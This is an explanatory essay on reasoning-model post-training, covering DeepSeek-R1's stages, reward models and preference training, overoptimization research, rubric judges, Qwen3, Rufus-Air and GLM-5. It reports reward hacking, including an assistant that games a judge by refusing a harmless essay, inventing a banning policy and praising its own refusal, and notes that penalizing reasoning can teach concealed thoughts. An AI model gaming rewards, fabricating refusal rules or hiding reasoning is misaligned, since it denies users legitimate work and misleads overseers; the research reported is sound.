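Versions of *DeepSeek-R1* differ on how much the rest of the pipeline added to R1-Zero's reasoning. The January 2025 version gives R1-Zero 71.0% on AIME, 8.8 points below R1. The revised version gives it 77.9%, only 1.9 points below R1, and puts it ahead of R1 on CNMO and GPQA. The January version credited the readable examples with making R1 perform better than R1-Zero, as well as making it more readable. The revised scores support the performance claim for code, but not consistently for mathematics and science.

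### Dev1: a few thousand readable examples

R1's training began with a cold start, DeepSeek's term for a small round of fine-tuning before any reinforcement learning. The team did this mainly for commercial reasons, because it wanted reasoning that users would find pleasant to read. The researchers had R1-Zero write several solutions to each of several thousand problems and kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, then a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary assistant model, translated mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question and added a short written solution at the end.

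R1's habit of reasoning in the first person comes from this stage. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues warn that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and say that it mostly reflects DeepSeek's choices and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

Dev1 scored far higher than R1-Zero on following instructions and on the two judged benchmarks, but its AIME score was 18.9 points lower. Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker reasoning to the small number of training examples. Dev1 never went through R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, so its lower score does not show forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability in a later stage. Dev1 is better compared with the pretrained model, which scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's training. Training on a few thousand worked examples raised that to 59.0%,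 Dev1's score.

On code, however, Dev1 beat R1-Zero. Most of its gain on LiveCodeBench came from problems of medium difficulty, where its success rate was 73.3%, compared with 58.8% for R1-Zero. This may be partly because the examples included competitive-programming problems, though R1-Zero had been trained on such problems too.

### Dev2: the reasoning stage

Dev2 is Dev1 after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and logic, which continued until the scores stopped improving. Because Dev2 was trained directly from Dev1 without a reward model, comparing the two gives the table's cleanest measure of what a reasoning stage does. AIME rose by 15.0 points, CNMO by 15.9 and LiveCodeBench by 6.0. AlpacaEval rose by 5.7 points, Arena-Hard fell by 3.8 and IFEval hardly changed. These results suggest that training on verifiable rewards improves reasoning a lot but does little to improve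 how a judge rates ordinary answers.

Dev2 still trailed R1-Zero in mathematics and science, possibly because it had less training. R1-Zero's training took 101,000 GPU hours, while all of R1's stages took 41,000. Dev2 also never had the longer response limit that R1-Zero had for its last 2,200 steps. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, R1-Zero and R1 together cost $294,000, including creating the fine-tuning data but not pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base.

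### The reward for keeping to one language

To stop the mixing of languages, the researchers added a third reward to those for accuracy and format:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words of the reasoning text in the target language}}{\text{all words of the reasoning text}}$$

If the reasoning about an English question has 950 English words and 50 Chinese ones, this reward is 0.95, so the formula gives partial credit. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), a newsletter article from the day after the release, instead describes the reward as a bonus for a complete match.

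The researchers add this share directly to the other rewards before GRPO compares the answers. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, correctness still has the largest effect on the advantages. But suppose four answers are all correct and well formatted, with language scores of 1, 1, 0.98 and 0.98. Their rewards differ only in language, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns that 0.02 difference into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, as large as those that separated right from wrong in the sum of primes. As the model improves and more groups are entirely correct, more of its updates depend on language alone.

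Guo and colleagues tested the language reward on a smaller 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on R1's data. They trained it by reinforcement learning for about 5,000 steps, once with the reward and once without. The model kept its reasoning in one language when trained with the reward, but mixed languages more and more as training went on without it. The AIME scores were about the same in both runs, and the LiveCodeBench score was slightly lower with the reward.

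The team accepted the loss in performance because people prefer text in one language. The language reward is therefore a small preference reward within the reasoning stage, although a program computes it. Its effect on R1's own performance is unknown, because the test used a model about a hundredth of R1's size and compared single runs. The test also measured language consistency but not how readable people found the text.

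### Dev3: starting again with 800,000 examples

Next, the researchers used Dev2 to generate training data. They sampled several answers to each of a large set of reasoning problems and kept only the correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. For some problems, a simple rule could not compare the model's answer with the reference answer, so they used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether the two agreed. They also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 examples.

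Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and many were reused from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3 added reasoning to some of these, but not to replies to greetings such as "hello". The full set contains about 4.3 billion tokens.

The team then discarded Dev2's parameters and trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on this data, so Dev3 learned from the reasoning stage only through written examples. Little of Dev2's reasoning ability seems to have been lost, as Dev3 scored 78.1% on AIME against Dev2's 74.0%. A likely reason for the higher score is that the reasoning examples included only Dev2's successful attempts.

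The same examples worked on other companies' models. When the researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, it reached 72.6% on AIME. A pretrained Qwen model of the same size reached only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of direct reinforcement learning. A smaller model can therefore learn to reason better from text written by a large model trained with reinforcement learning than from its own reinforcement learning.

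The general examples also raised IFEval by 6.1 points and AlpacaEval by 6.3. Aider-Polyglot rose from 25.6% to 44.8%, which Guo and colleagues attribute to added software-engineering data. These gains came without a preference reward, so some of R1's improvement as a general assistant came from imitation.

### The final stage: both rewards together

The last stage continued from Dev3 and combined three rewards:

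$$R=R_{\text{reasoning}}+R_{\text{general}}+R_{\text{language}}$$

$$R_{\text{reasoning}}=R_{\text{accuracy}}+R_{\text{format}},\qquad R_{\text{general}}=R_{\text{reward model}}+R_{\text{format}}$$

The formula describes a mixed batch. A program still checks the answers to reasoning problems, while two reward models cover the general prompts. One scores the helpfulness of the final text, and the other judges the safety of the whole response when a prompt is about something dangerous. The format and language rewards apply in every case.

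The stage lasted 1,700 steps. The first 1,300 were a second round of reasoning training, without general prompts or a reward model. According to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers added both only for the last 400 steps, because longer training on the preference reward risked reward hacking. If the batches stayed at 32 prompts, those 400 steps covered 12,800 prompts, compared with about 333,000 in R1-Zero's training. The researchers also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices, from 1 to 0.7, because higher values produced incoherent text at this stage.

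The January paper included none of this schedule. Interconnects asked at the time how DeepSeek had balanced the two kinds of data and whether it had needed extra steps to protect the model's performance. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team added technical details in response to peer review. The later paper gives the timing and the number of prompts of each kind, but not the proportions used during those 400 steps.

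### Which reward earned the final gains?

From Dev3 to R1, AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points, Arena-Hard by 16.7 and IFEval by 5.2. AIME rose by 1.7 points, about half a problem on a 30-problem test. Guo and colleagues call the improvements in mathematics and code marginal, which fits AIME and LiveCodeBench. But the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than in any earlier stage, and Aider-Polyglot rose by 8.5.

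The preference rewards probably produced most of the gain on the two judged benchmarks. An earlier reasoning stage without these rewards raised Dev1's AlpacaEval score by only 5.7 points and lowered its Arena-Hard score. By the same reasoning, the 1,300 steps of further training on checkable problems are the more likely cause of the higher Codeforces rating. But both conclusions are inferred from another stage with a different starting model. Scores from step 1,300, just before the preference rewards were added, would have separated the two effects, but DeepSeek didn't publish them.

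The two benchmarks judged by GPT-4 Turbo also resemble the model's training. The helpfulness reward model learned from comparisons that used a prompt in Arena-Hard's format. The 16.7-point gain on Arena-Hard therefore partly reflects the similarity between the benchmark's scoring and the reward. Readers may also have preferred R1's answers to Dev3's, but the stage-by-stage results include no human votes.

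The missing checkpoint matters even more for judging whether preference training harmed the model's reasoning. R1 scored 1.7 points higher than Dev3 on AIME, but that is the net change over all 1,700 steps. The table would look the same if the model had gained 4 points in the first 1,300 steps and lost 2.3 in the last 400, when preference training took place.

DeepSeek did not train a version with the preference stage before the reasoning stage. The results therefore show that a pipeline in this order can produce a model that is strong on both kinds of benchmark, but not that the order was the reason. Guo and colleagues argue for alternating fine-tuning with reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning finds ways of reasoning that human examples lack, while fine-tuning covers tasks with no reliable reward. This argument supports using both methods, and it would still hold if the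 preference stage came earlier.

### Factual recall in English and Chinese

Scores on SimpleQA, an English benchmark, rose by about 5 to 10 points with every round of reinforcement learning and fell at both fine-tuning stages. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered 20.1% of the questions correctly, and reinforcement learning raised that to 30.3% in R1-Zero. Dev1, fine-tuned from the same base, scored 17.8%, and reinforcement learning raised that to 28.2% in Dev2. The score fell to 24.9% in Dev3, and the final round of reinforcement learning brought R1 to 30.1%.

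Scores on C-Eval, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in Chinese, follow the same pattern. The two fine-tuned models scored 85.7% and 86.4%, and the three models that had just completed reinforcement learning scored between 91.8% and 92.8%. Training on mathematics and code probably did not teach the models many new facts. More likely, longer reasoning helped them recover what they had learned in pretraining, though DeepSeek did not test this.

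The Chinese version of SimpleQA broke the pattern in the final stage, when the score fell from 66.9% to 63.7%. Reinforcement learning had earlier raised it from 58.8% to 64.2% between Dev1 and Dev2. According to the January version of *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3, which reached 68.0%, because R1 tended to refuse certain questions after the safety training in the final stage. The paper reports that R1 could have scored more than 70% without that training.

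SimpleQA's score counts only correct answers, so a refusal lowers it as much as an error does. A general loss of knowledge would probably have lowered the English score too, but that score rose by 5.2 points in the same stage. Refusals caused by safety training are therefore a plausible explanation for the drop. However, the January paper doesn't report the benchmark's refusal rate or scores from a run without safety training. The later supplement repeats much of the discussion of results but omits this explanation.

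## How is the preference stage built, and why is it kept short?

Developers build the preference stage around a reward model, which they sometimes train on another AI model's judgments instead of people's. They keep the stage short because a reward model only approximates what people want, and with enough training the assistant exploits the reward model's errors. DeepSeek stopped after 400 steps, and NVIDIA ran about 800 for Nemotron-Cascade. AI judges that reason before they score can keep measured quality rising longer, but in a 2026 test with up to 1,200 steps, the late gains came from answers that fooled the judges.

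### Where the preferences come from

Guo and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge for R1's helpfulness model. The supplement includes the judge's instructions, which were to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with that answer and correct any mistakes. It then had to weigh helpfulness, relevance and conciseness and give one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one answer to "significantly better" for the other.

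DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, because a model's judgment may depend on which answer comes first. The researchers averaged the four judgments and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. They also made the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset, so that the reward model would be less likely to score answers higher just for being longer. This left 66,000 pairs, none of them about reasoning problems.

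R1's safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts, each with a model's response and a label of "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. It scores one response at a time instead of comparing two. During R1's training, each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and responses to it received only that set's score, so refusing a dangerous request was not penalized as unhelpful.

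For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward model on 82,000 pairs of answers. About 46,000 pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets of human judgments. The team generated the other pairs, about 36,000, with two DeepSeek models. The weaker model answered the real request, the stronger one answered a slightly off-topic version of it, and the weaker model's answer was labeled as better. Without this method, the reward model could have distinguished good answers from bad ones too easily. Asking strong models for subtly wrong answers did not work.

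| | R1, helpfulness | R1, safety | Nemotron-Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 66,000 pairs | 106,000 labelled responses | 82,000 pairs |
| Source of the judgments | DeepSeek-V3 | Labels based on DeepSeek's guidelines | People for about 56% of pairs, the way the pair was made for the rest |
| Text it scores | Final summary | Reasoning text and summary | Final answer |

"Human preference" is therefore a loose description of both stages. People influenced R1's helpfulness score only indirectly, through the instructions they wrote for the judge and whatever DeepSeek-V3 had learned from them. An AI judge makes it easy to collect four judgments per pair, but repetition only averages out random errors. If DeepSeek-V3 consistently overrates a certain kind of answer, all four judgments will have the same bias, and the reward model will learn it.

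### Scoring the answer without the reasoning

R1's helpfulness model scores only the final summary, because Guo and colleagues wanted it to assess how useful the response was to the user while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning. Their safety model also scores the reasoning, which can contain harmful content even when the summary doesn't. For example, the summary might refuse to explain how to make a weapon after the reasoning has already given the instructions.

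There are two other arguments against scoring the reasoning. A reward model trained on finished answers may give low scores to the false starts and second thoughts that help a model solve a problem. Penalizing thoughts in a model's reasoning could also teach it to leave them out while still acting on them, which would make the reasoning less useful for spotting problems. This second concern applies to R1's safety score. Both teams explain what they chose to score, but neither reports an experiment comparing the alternatives.

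Training still changes the reasoning when only the answer is scored, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Any reasoning that leads to a high-scoring answer therefore becomes more likely.

Nemotron-Cascade's reward also affects the reasoning more directly in two ways. If a response hits the 12,000-token limit before the reasoning ends, the reward model scores the whole fragment. The score is usually low because the reward model's training data included no unfinished reasoning, and this pushes the model being trained towards shorter reasoning. If a response to an English prompt contains any non-English text, even within the reasoning, it gets the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

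### Why more training can make answers worse

The standard account of reward hacking in this stage is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgments to track the true quality of answers throughout training would have been too expensive, so the OpenAI team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then trained an assistant to score well on a proxy and tracked both its proxy and gold scores.

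The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the assistant has moved from its starting point, $\alpha$ sets the initial gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly exploitation of the proxy reduces that gain. The gain peaks where the derivative is zero, at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and returns to zero at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e$ (about 2.7) times as far from the start. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula holds that far, training for about 2.7 times as many steps as it takes to reach the peak leaves the assistant no better than when it started.

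Larger proxies reached higher peaks, and so did proxies trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model did little better than chance. A larger assistant did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one.

Random error explains only part of this pattern. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting answers with high proxy scores would then also select errors that raise the score, so true quality would rise, on average, by only half as much as the proxy score. But it would still rise, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must have another cause. One possibility is that the reward model becomes less accurate on the unusual answers that training produces.

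### What went wrong in practice

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek saw a similar divergence when they used their helpfulness reward model. Over about 700 steps, the reward rose while the success rate on Codeforces problems fell. Their plot of the success rate runs from 28% to 36%, so the drop was at most eight percentage points. They attribute the divergence to biases in the reward model.

This curve is weaker evidence of reward hacking than Gao and colleagues' result because the helpfulness model was never meant to predict success at programming contests. An assistant could lose coding skill while its ordinary answers really became more helpful. Still, the curve shows that a long preference stage can reduce coding skill, which is reason enough to stop early.

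Wang and colleagues found that the reward model's scores became misleading when a prompt was unlike those in its training data, and training often became unstable or collapsed. They therefore took the prompts for the preference stage from the reward model's own dataset. They also left out competitive programming prompts and the mathematics prompts that had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%.

With these restrictions, the stage ran for about 800 steps without a KL penalty. At 128 prompts per step, it used about 102,000 prompts, compared with an estimated 12,800 for DeepSeek. That is twice as many steps as DeepSeek's stage but eight times as many prompts, so a safe number of steps for one project is a poor guide for another.

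### Stopping early, KL penalties and larger reward models

Stopping early is the simplest remedy, and theory now offers a reason for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much an assistant can improve from $M$ comparisons if its KL divergence from the starting model is at most $K$:

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

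In this formula, $\sigma$ is the spread in the true quality of answers, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimization. Ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to the useful $K$, which raises the greatest possible gain by about 14% if $pM$ is 1,000.

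The formula matched experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. However, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not use reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't translate directly into a number of training steps. Their theory also assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others. A real reward model starts from a pretrained language model and can generalize to answers that nobody has compared, so it may support more training than the formula allows.

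A KL penalty works much like early stopping. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not change the score at any given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. Developers still use the penalty for stability. According to NVIDIA's *Stage 2*, a training guide for its Nemotron 3 Super model, the preference stage is the only one with a KL penalty, at a weight of 0.0001.

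Wang and colleagues found that small reward models needed extra measures to keep the assistant improving for longer. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a KL penalty, the assistant peaked at step 350. Averaging the loss within each answer before averaging across answers moved the peak to step 550. Also squeezing the rewards into the range from −1 to 1 moved it to step 950.

| Training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model | Best step | Arena-Hard | AIME 2025 |
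|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 52.6 |
| KL penalty and averaging within answers | 550 | 48.7 | 53.2 |
| KL penalty, averaging within answers and limited rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 51.2 |

The longest run had the best Arena-Hard score but the worst AIME score. The differences are small, but they suggest that a stable run isn't necessarily better. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of these techniques.

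Size is not a complete solution, however. DeepSeek kept its preference stage short even though its helpfulness model has the same architecture as the 671-billion-parameter R1. NVIDIA has also tried training on all tasks at once, which *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports is less prone to reward hacking than training in separate stages. Yet *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) puts preference training in a separate final stage to improve instruction following, robustness and general interaction quality.

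### Judges that reason before they score

The reward models described so far produce a score without writing anything. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that this makes them prone to reward hacking. The newer alternative, a generative reward model, writes out an assessment before it gives a score. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one that NVIDIA trained from a Qwen reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning on data that included HelpSteer3 and votes from users of a chatbot-comparison site. The model takes a conversation and two candidate answers, describes the answers' strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them.

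The report says that such judges generalize better than conventional reward models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) replaces the earlier 72-billion-parameter model with the same kind of judge. To prevent padding, NVIDIA still adjusts the scores for length and adds a bonus for concise answers that are good enough.

The most direct evidence on longer training comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), who repeated the gold-and-proxy design with modern models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained three small assistants for up to 1,200 steps.

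Every assistant trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed its decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented the decline. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

Liu and colleagues found that the fast rise was misleading when they read the answers of a Llama assistant with 8 billion parameters. When asked for an essay on successful habits, the assistant refused, invented a platform policy that banned such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The same strategy appeared consistently in the more than 100 answers they inspected. It got high scores from the gold judge even after they rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against it. It also won about 90% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 on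 the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, which put the assistant slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1.

Better agreement with the gold judge did not protect against reward hacking. On a fixed set of answers, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 for agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet of the two, only the non-reasoning judge led to a falling gold score. Reasoning judges that had not learned from the gold judge's written reasoning also led to falling gold scores. A plausible explanation is that copying the gold judge's reasoning also copied its flaws, so answers that exploited those flaws scored well with both judges.

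These results favour a short stage even with a reasoning judge. The judge that measures progress may share a weakness with the judge that gives the reward, so a rising score is no longer a reliable sign that training can safely continue. Aggarwal and colleagues got better results by training the judge on answers from the model it would later judge, and this judge also outperformed an untrained gpt-oss-120b. Training the judge this way may help it with unfamiliar answers, but it does not rule out tricks that the model learns only late in its own training.

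### Judges that follow written criteria

Developers can also give the judge written standards. Nemotron 3 Super's judge follows a set of principles. Other projects use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, each with a weight $w_k$. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion ($g_k=1$) or not ($g_k=0$), and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

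$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for advising an emergency call, 3 for naming the likely causes and 2 for listing risk factors. An answer that meets the first two criteria earns 8 of the 10 points, a score of 0.8. It would still score 0.8 if it also contained a false statement about a drug, unless another criterion covered that mistake.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three leading models checked the criteria that each judge newly counted as met during training. On medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the assistant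 trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

A better judge therefore allowed longer training, as measured by the rubrics. But when the panel compared whole medical answers without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so longer answers had more chances to earn points. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this explanation rests on correlations. They ran each setting only once, and all their judges were models.

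Researchers have since proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some of the criteria at random during training, so that the assistant cannot rely on any single one. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. Repairing rubrics is the more promising approach to the problem with the strong judge, since hiding criteria cannot supply a missing one. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts which known weaknesses of a judge an assistant will exploit, so that developers can screen judges in advance.

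Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to decide when to stop training that doesn't need an outside panel. They have the assistant write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the assistant learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising long after that point.

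## Does a later preference stage weaken reasoning?

In the few pipelines with published scores, a late preference stage has lowered mathematics and coding scores only slightly. The clearest loss is in one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which fell 2.4 points on a hard mathematics benchmark and 2.7 on a hard coding benchmark after its reasoning stage. Most of the mathematics loss and a little under half of the coding loss occurred before the developers used any preference reward, while they were teaching the model to answer without reasoning first.

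In 2022, before reasoning models, Ouyang and colleagues found that training GPT-3 on human preferences to make InstructGPT lowered its scores on several public language benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. They called this loss an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing pretraining data into the reinforcement learning. GPT-3 had not been through a reasoning stage first, so their result shows only that preference training can damage other skills.

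### Qwen3's four stages

An Yang, Anfeng Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, describe how Alibaba trained its two flagship models, which have 235 billion and 32 billion parameters:

1. **Cold start.** The team fine-tuned the pretrained model on a deliberately small set of long solutions to problems with checkable answers.
2. **Reasoning stage.** Reinforcement learning with GRPO used 3,995 problems, each with a verifier. Over 170 steps, the larger model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.
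3. **Merging the modes.** More fine-tuning taught the model to either reason at length or answer at once, depending on a flag in the prompt.
4. **General reinforcement learning.** This covered more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction following, tool use and open-ended requests.

The third stage included some protection for reasoning. The team selected its "thinking" examples from the model's own solutions to the cold-start problems, so that fine-tuning would not lower performance. The "non-thinking" examples covered mathematics and code as well as writing, translation and role-play.

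The fourth stage combined three kinds of reward. Rules scored some answers, and an older Qwen model scored others against a reference answer. A reward model trained on human preferences scored answers to requests that had no reference answer.

### What each stage cost

The Qwen team tested the 32-billion-parameter model after each of the last three stages. These are its scores in thinking mode. CounterFactQA, an in-house benchmark, tests whether a model notices that a question is based on a false premise.

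| Benchmark | After the reasoning stage | After merging the modes | After general reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |

The AIME score fell by 1.9 points after the modes were merged and by 0.5 after the general stage. The team averaged 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, so chance variation between attempts gives the difference between two scores a standard error of up to 1.2 points. The 0.5-point drop is therefore too small to distinguish from no change. The 1.9-point drop is more likely to be real, though it comes from a single training run. The LiveCodeBench score fell slightly more after the general stage (1.5 points) than after the merge (1.2 points).

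We cannot attribute even the general stage's share of the reasoning loss to preferences alone, because that stage used all three kinds of reward to update the model. The rule-based rewards might have partly offset a larger loss or caused some of the observed one. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scores rose slightly in its last stage, which also mixed rewards.

The Qwen team conjectures that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized ability to solve hard problems. The team accepted this loss in exchange for versatility. The explanation fits both stages, since each added general tasks, but the team did not test it, for example by repeating the general stage without the preference reward.

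Two other results suggest that the damage was narrow. In non-thinking mode, the general stage raised the same model's AIME score from 28.5% to 31.0% and its GPQA Diamond score from 50.4% to 54.6%, so the stage did not erase mathematical or scientific knowledge. The larger Qwen3 model shows no sign of a loss on AIME 2024. It scored 85.1% at the end of its reasoning stage and 85.7% when finished, although the test settings may have differed.

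### A preference stage measured on its own

Amazon's *Rufus-Air* gives a cleaner measurement, because its last stage trained only on a reward model's scores. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open pretrained model with 106 billion parameters, then put it through seven stages of reinforcement learning. They began with mathematics and science, continued with code, instruction following and three kinds of tool use, and ended with preferences, using an open reward model with 8 billion parameters to score the answers.

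| Benchmark | What it tests | Before the preference stage | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Difficult requests, judged by a model | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | Writing, judged by a model | 38.6 | 53.0 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 85.0 | 83.75 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| IFBench | Checkable constraints on an answer | 80.0 | 80.7 |
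| HLE-Verified | Expert questions, with web search | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| Seal-0 | Questions on which web sources conflict | 54.0 | 51.4 |

The drop on AIME 2024 equals less than half a problem out of 30. The Seal-0 score fell further, by 2.6 points, but scores on two other search benchmarks hardly changed. By contrast, the creative-writing score rose by more than 14 points.

AIME scores also change by this much without preference training. Rufus-Air's reasoning stage lowered AIME 2025 from 90.8% to 88.0% and AIME 2026 from 90.0% to 87.4%, while raising GPQA by 5.3 points. A drop of two or three points after a preference stage is therefore weak evidence that preference training caused it.

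Keeping the losses small depended on the choice of prompts. Chang and colleagues first tried an unfiltered public set of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the model became noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. They then tried more varied and complex prompts from HelpSteer3, but the reward model could not score the answers reliably, and scientific reasoning and instruction following declined. They returned to the first set, removed items with missing or degenerate answers, and released the model from step 29. They give no figures for the failed runs, but the pattern matches what NVIDIA found with Nemotron-Cascade, where the preference stage worked best on prompts whose answers the reward model could score reliably.

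### Forgetting

Any later stage can damage earlier skills because it changes the same parameters. Chang and colleagues note this risk in their own pipeline and warn that a sensible order of stages does not protect earlier gains. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports the same problem within verifiable training. When NVIDIA trained the model on only one kind of task, its scores on other benchmarks fell severely, whereas training on all the tasks together gave stable gains. Such forgetting is therefore the best-supported explanation for reasoning losses, and it does not depend on anything specific to preference training.

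*GLM-5* (2026), a report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on a 744-billion-parameter model, describes a final training step to repair forgetting. After fine-tuning, the team trained the model on reasoning, then on long tasks with tools, and then on general quality. The general stage combined rules with two kinds of learned reward, and used answers written by human experts as examples of style. The team warns that such a sequence can gradually degrade earlier abilities, so it added the final step, called on-policy cross-stage distillation.

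In this step, saved versions of the model from earlier stages become teachers. GLM-5 writes an answer to a prompt from one teacher's training set, and that teacher evaluates every token $y_t$ given the prompt $x$ and the text so far:

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the current model gives it 0.4, the advantage is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher's probability is only 0.1, the advantage is −1.39 and training makes the token less likely. If the two agree, nothing changes. The teacher can be the version saved after the reasoning stage for a mathematics problem, and the version saved after the general stage for a general request.

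The method needs no checker or reward model, and it needs only one answer per prompt because there is no group average to compute. The GLM-5 team says it quickly recovers lost skills, but gives no scores from before and after. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* offers some support for the claim. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, distillation from a stronger teacher raised AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 74.4%, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% and took about ten times as many GPU hours. However, in that experiment distillation was used to add new skill to a small model, not to restore skill that a later stage had erased.

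### Shorter reasoning

A preference for brief answers could weaken reasoning if it led the model to stop checking its work. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that the responses of NVIDIA's model of the same name instead grew rapidly longer at first during preference training. Most of the growth was in the reasoning text, although the judge received only the final answer. The team considered this extra reasoning redundant, since most prompts in the stage were not difficult, and added a reward for brevity.

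The reward compares each response with others to the same prompt. If $\ell_i$ is the length of its reasoning, the response first gets a weight

$$w_i=1-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

and training then adds half the difference between $w_i$ and the group's average weight to its score. Suppose three responses use 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens of reasoning. Their weights are 1, 0.75 and 0, so the adjustments are about +0.21, +0.08 and −0.29, on top of a helpfulness score between 1 and 5. A similar formula applies to the length of the final answer.

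The team writes that, with these adjustments and the bonus for good concise answers, verbosity fell by 30% during training "without sacrificing accuracy". It does not give benchmark scores from before or after the preference stage, so the size of any loss in mathematics is unknown.

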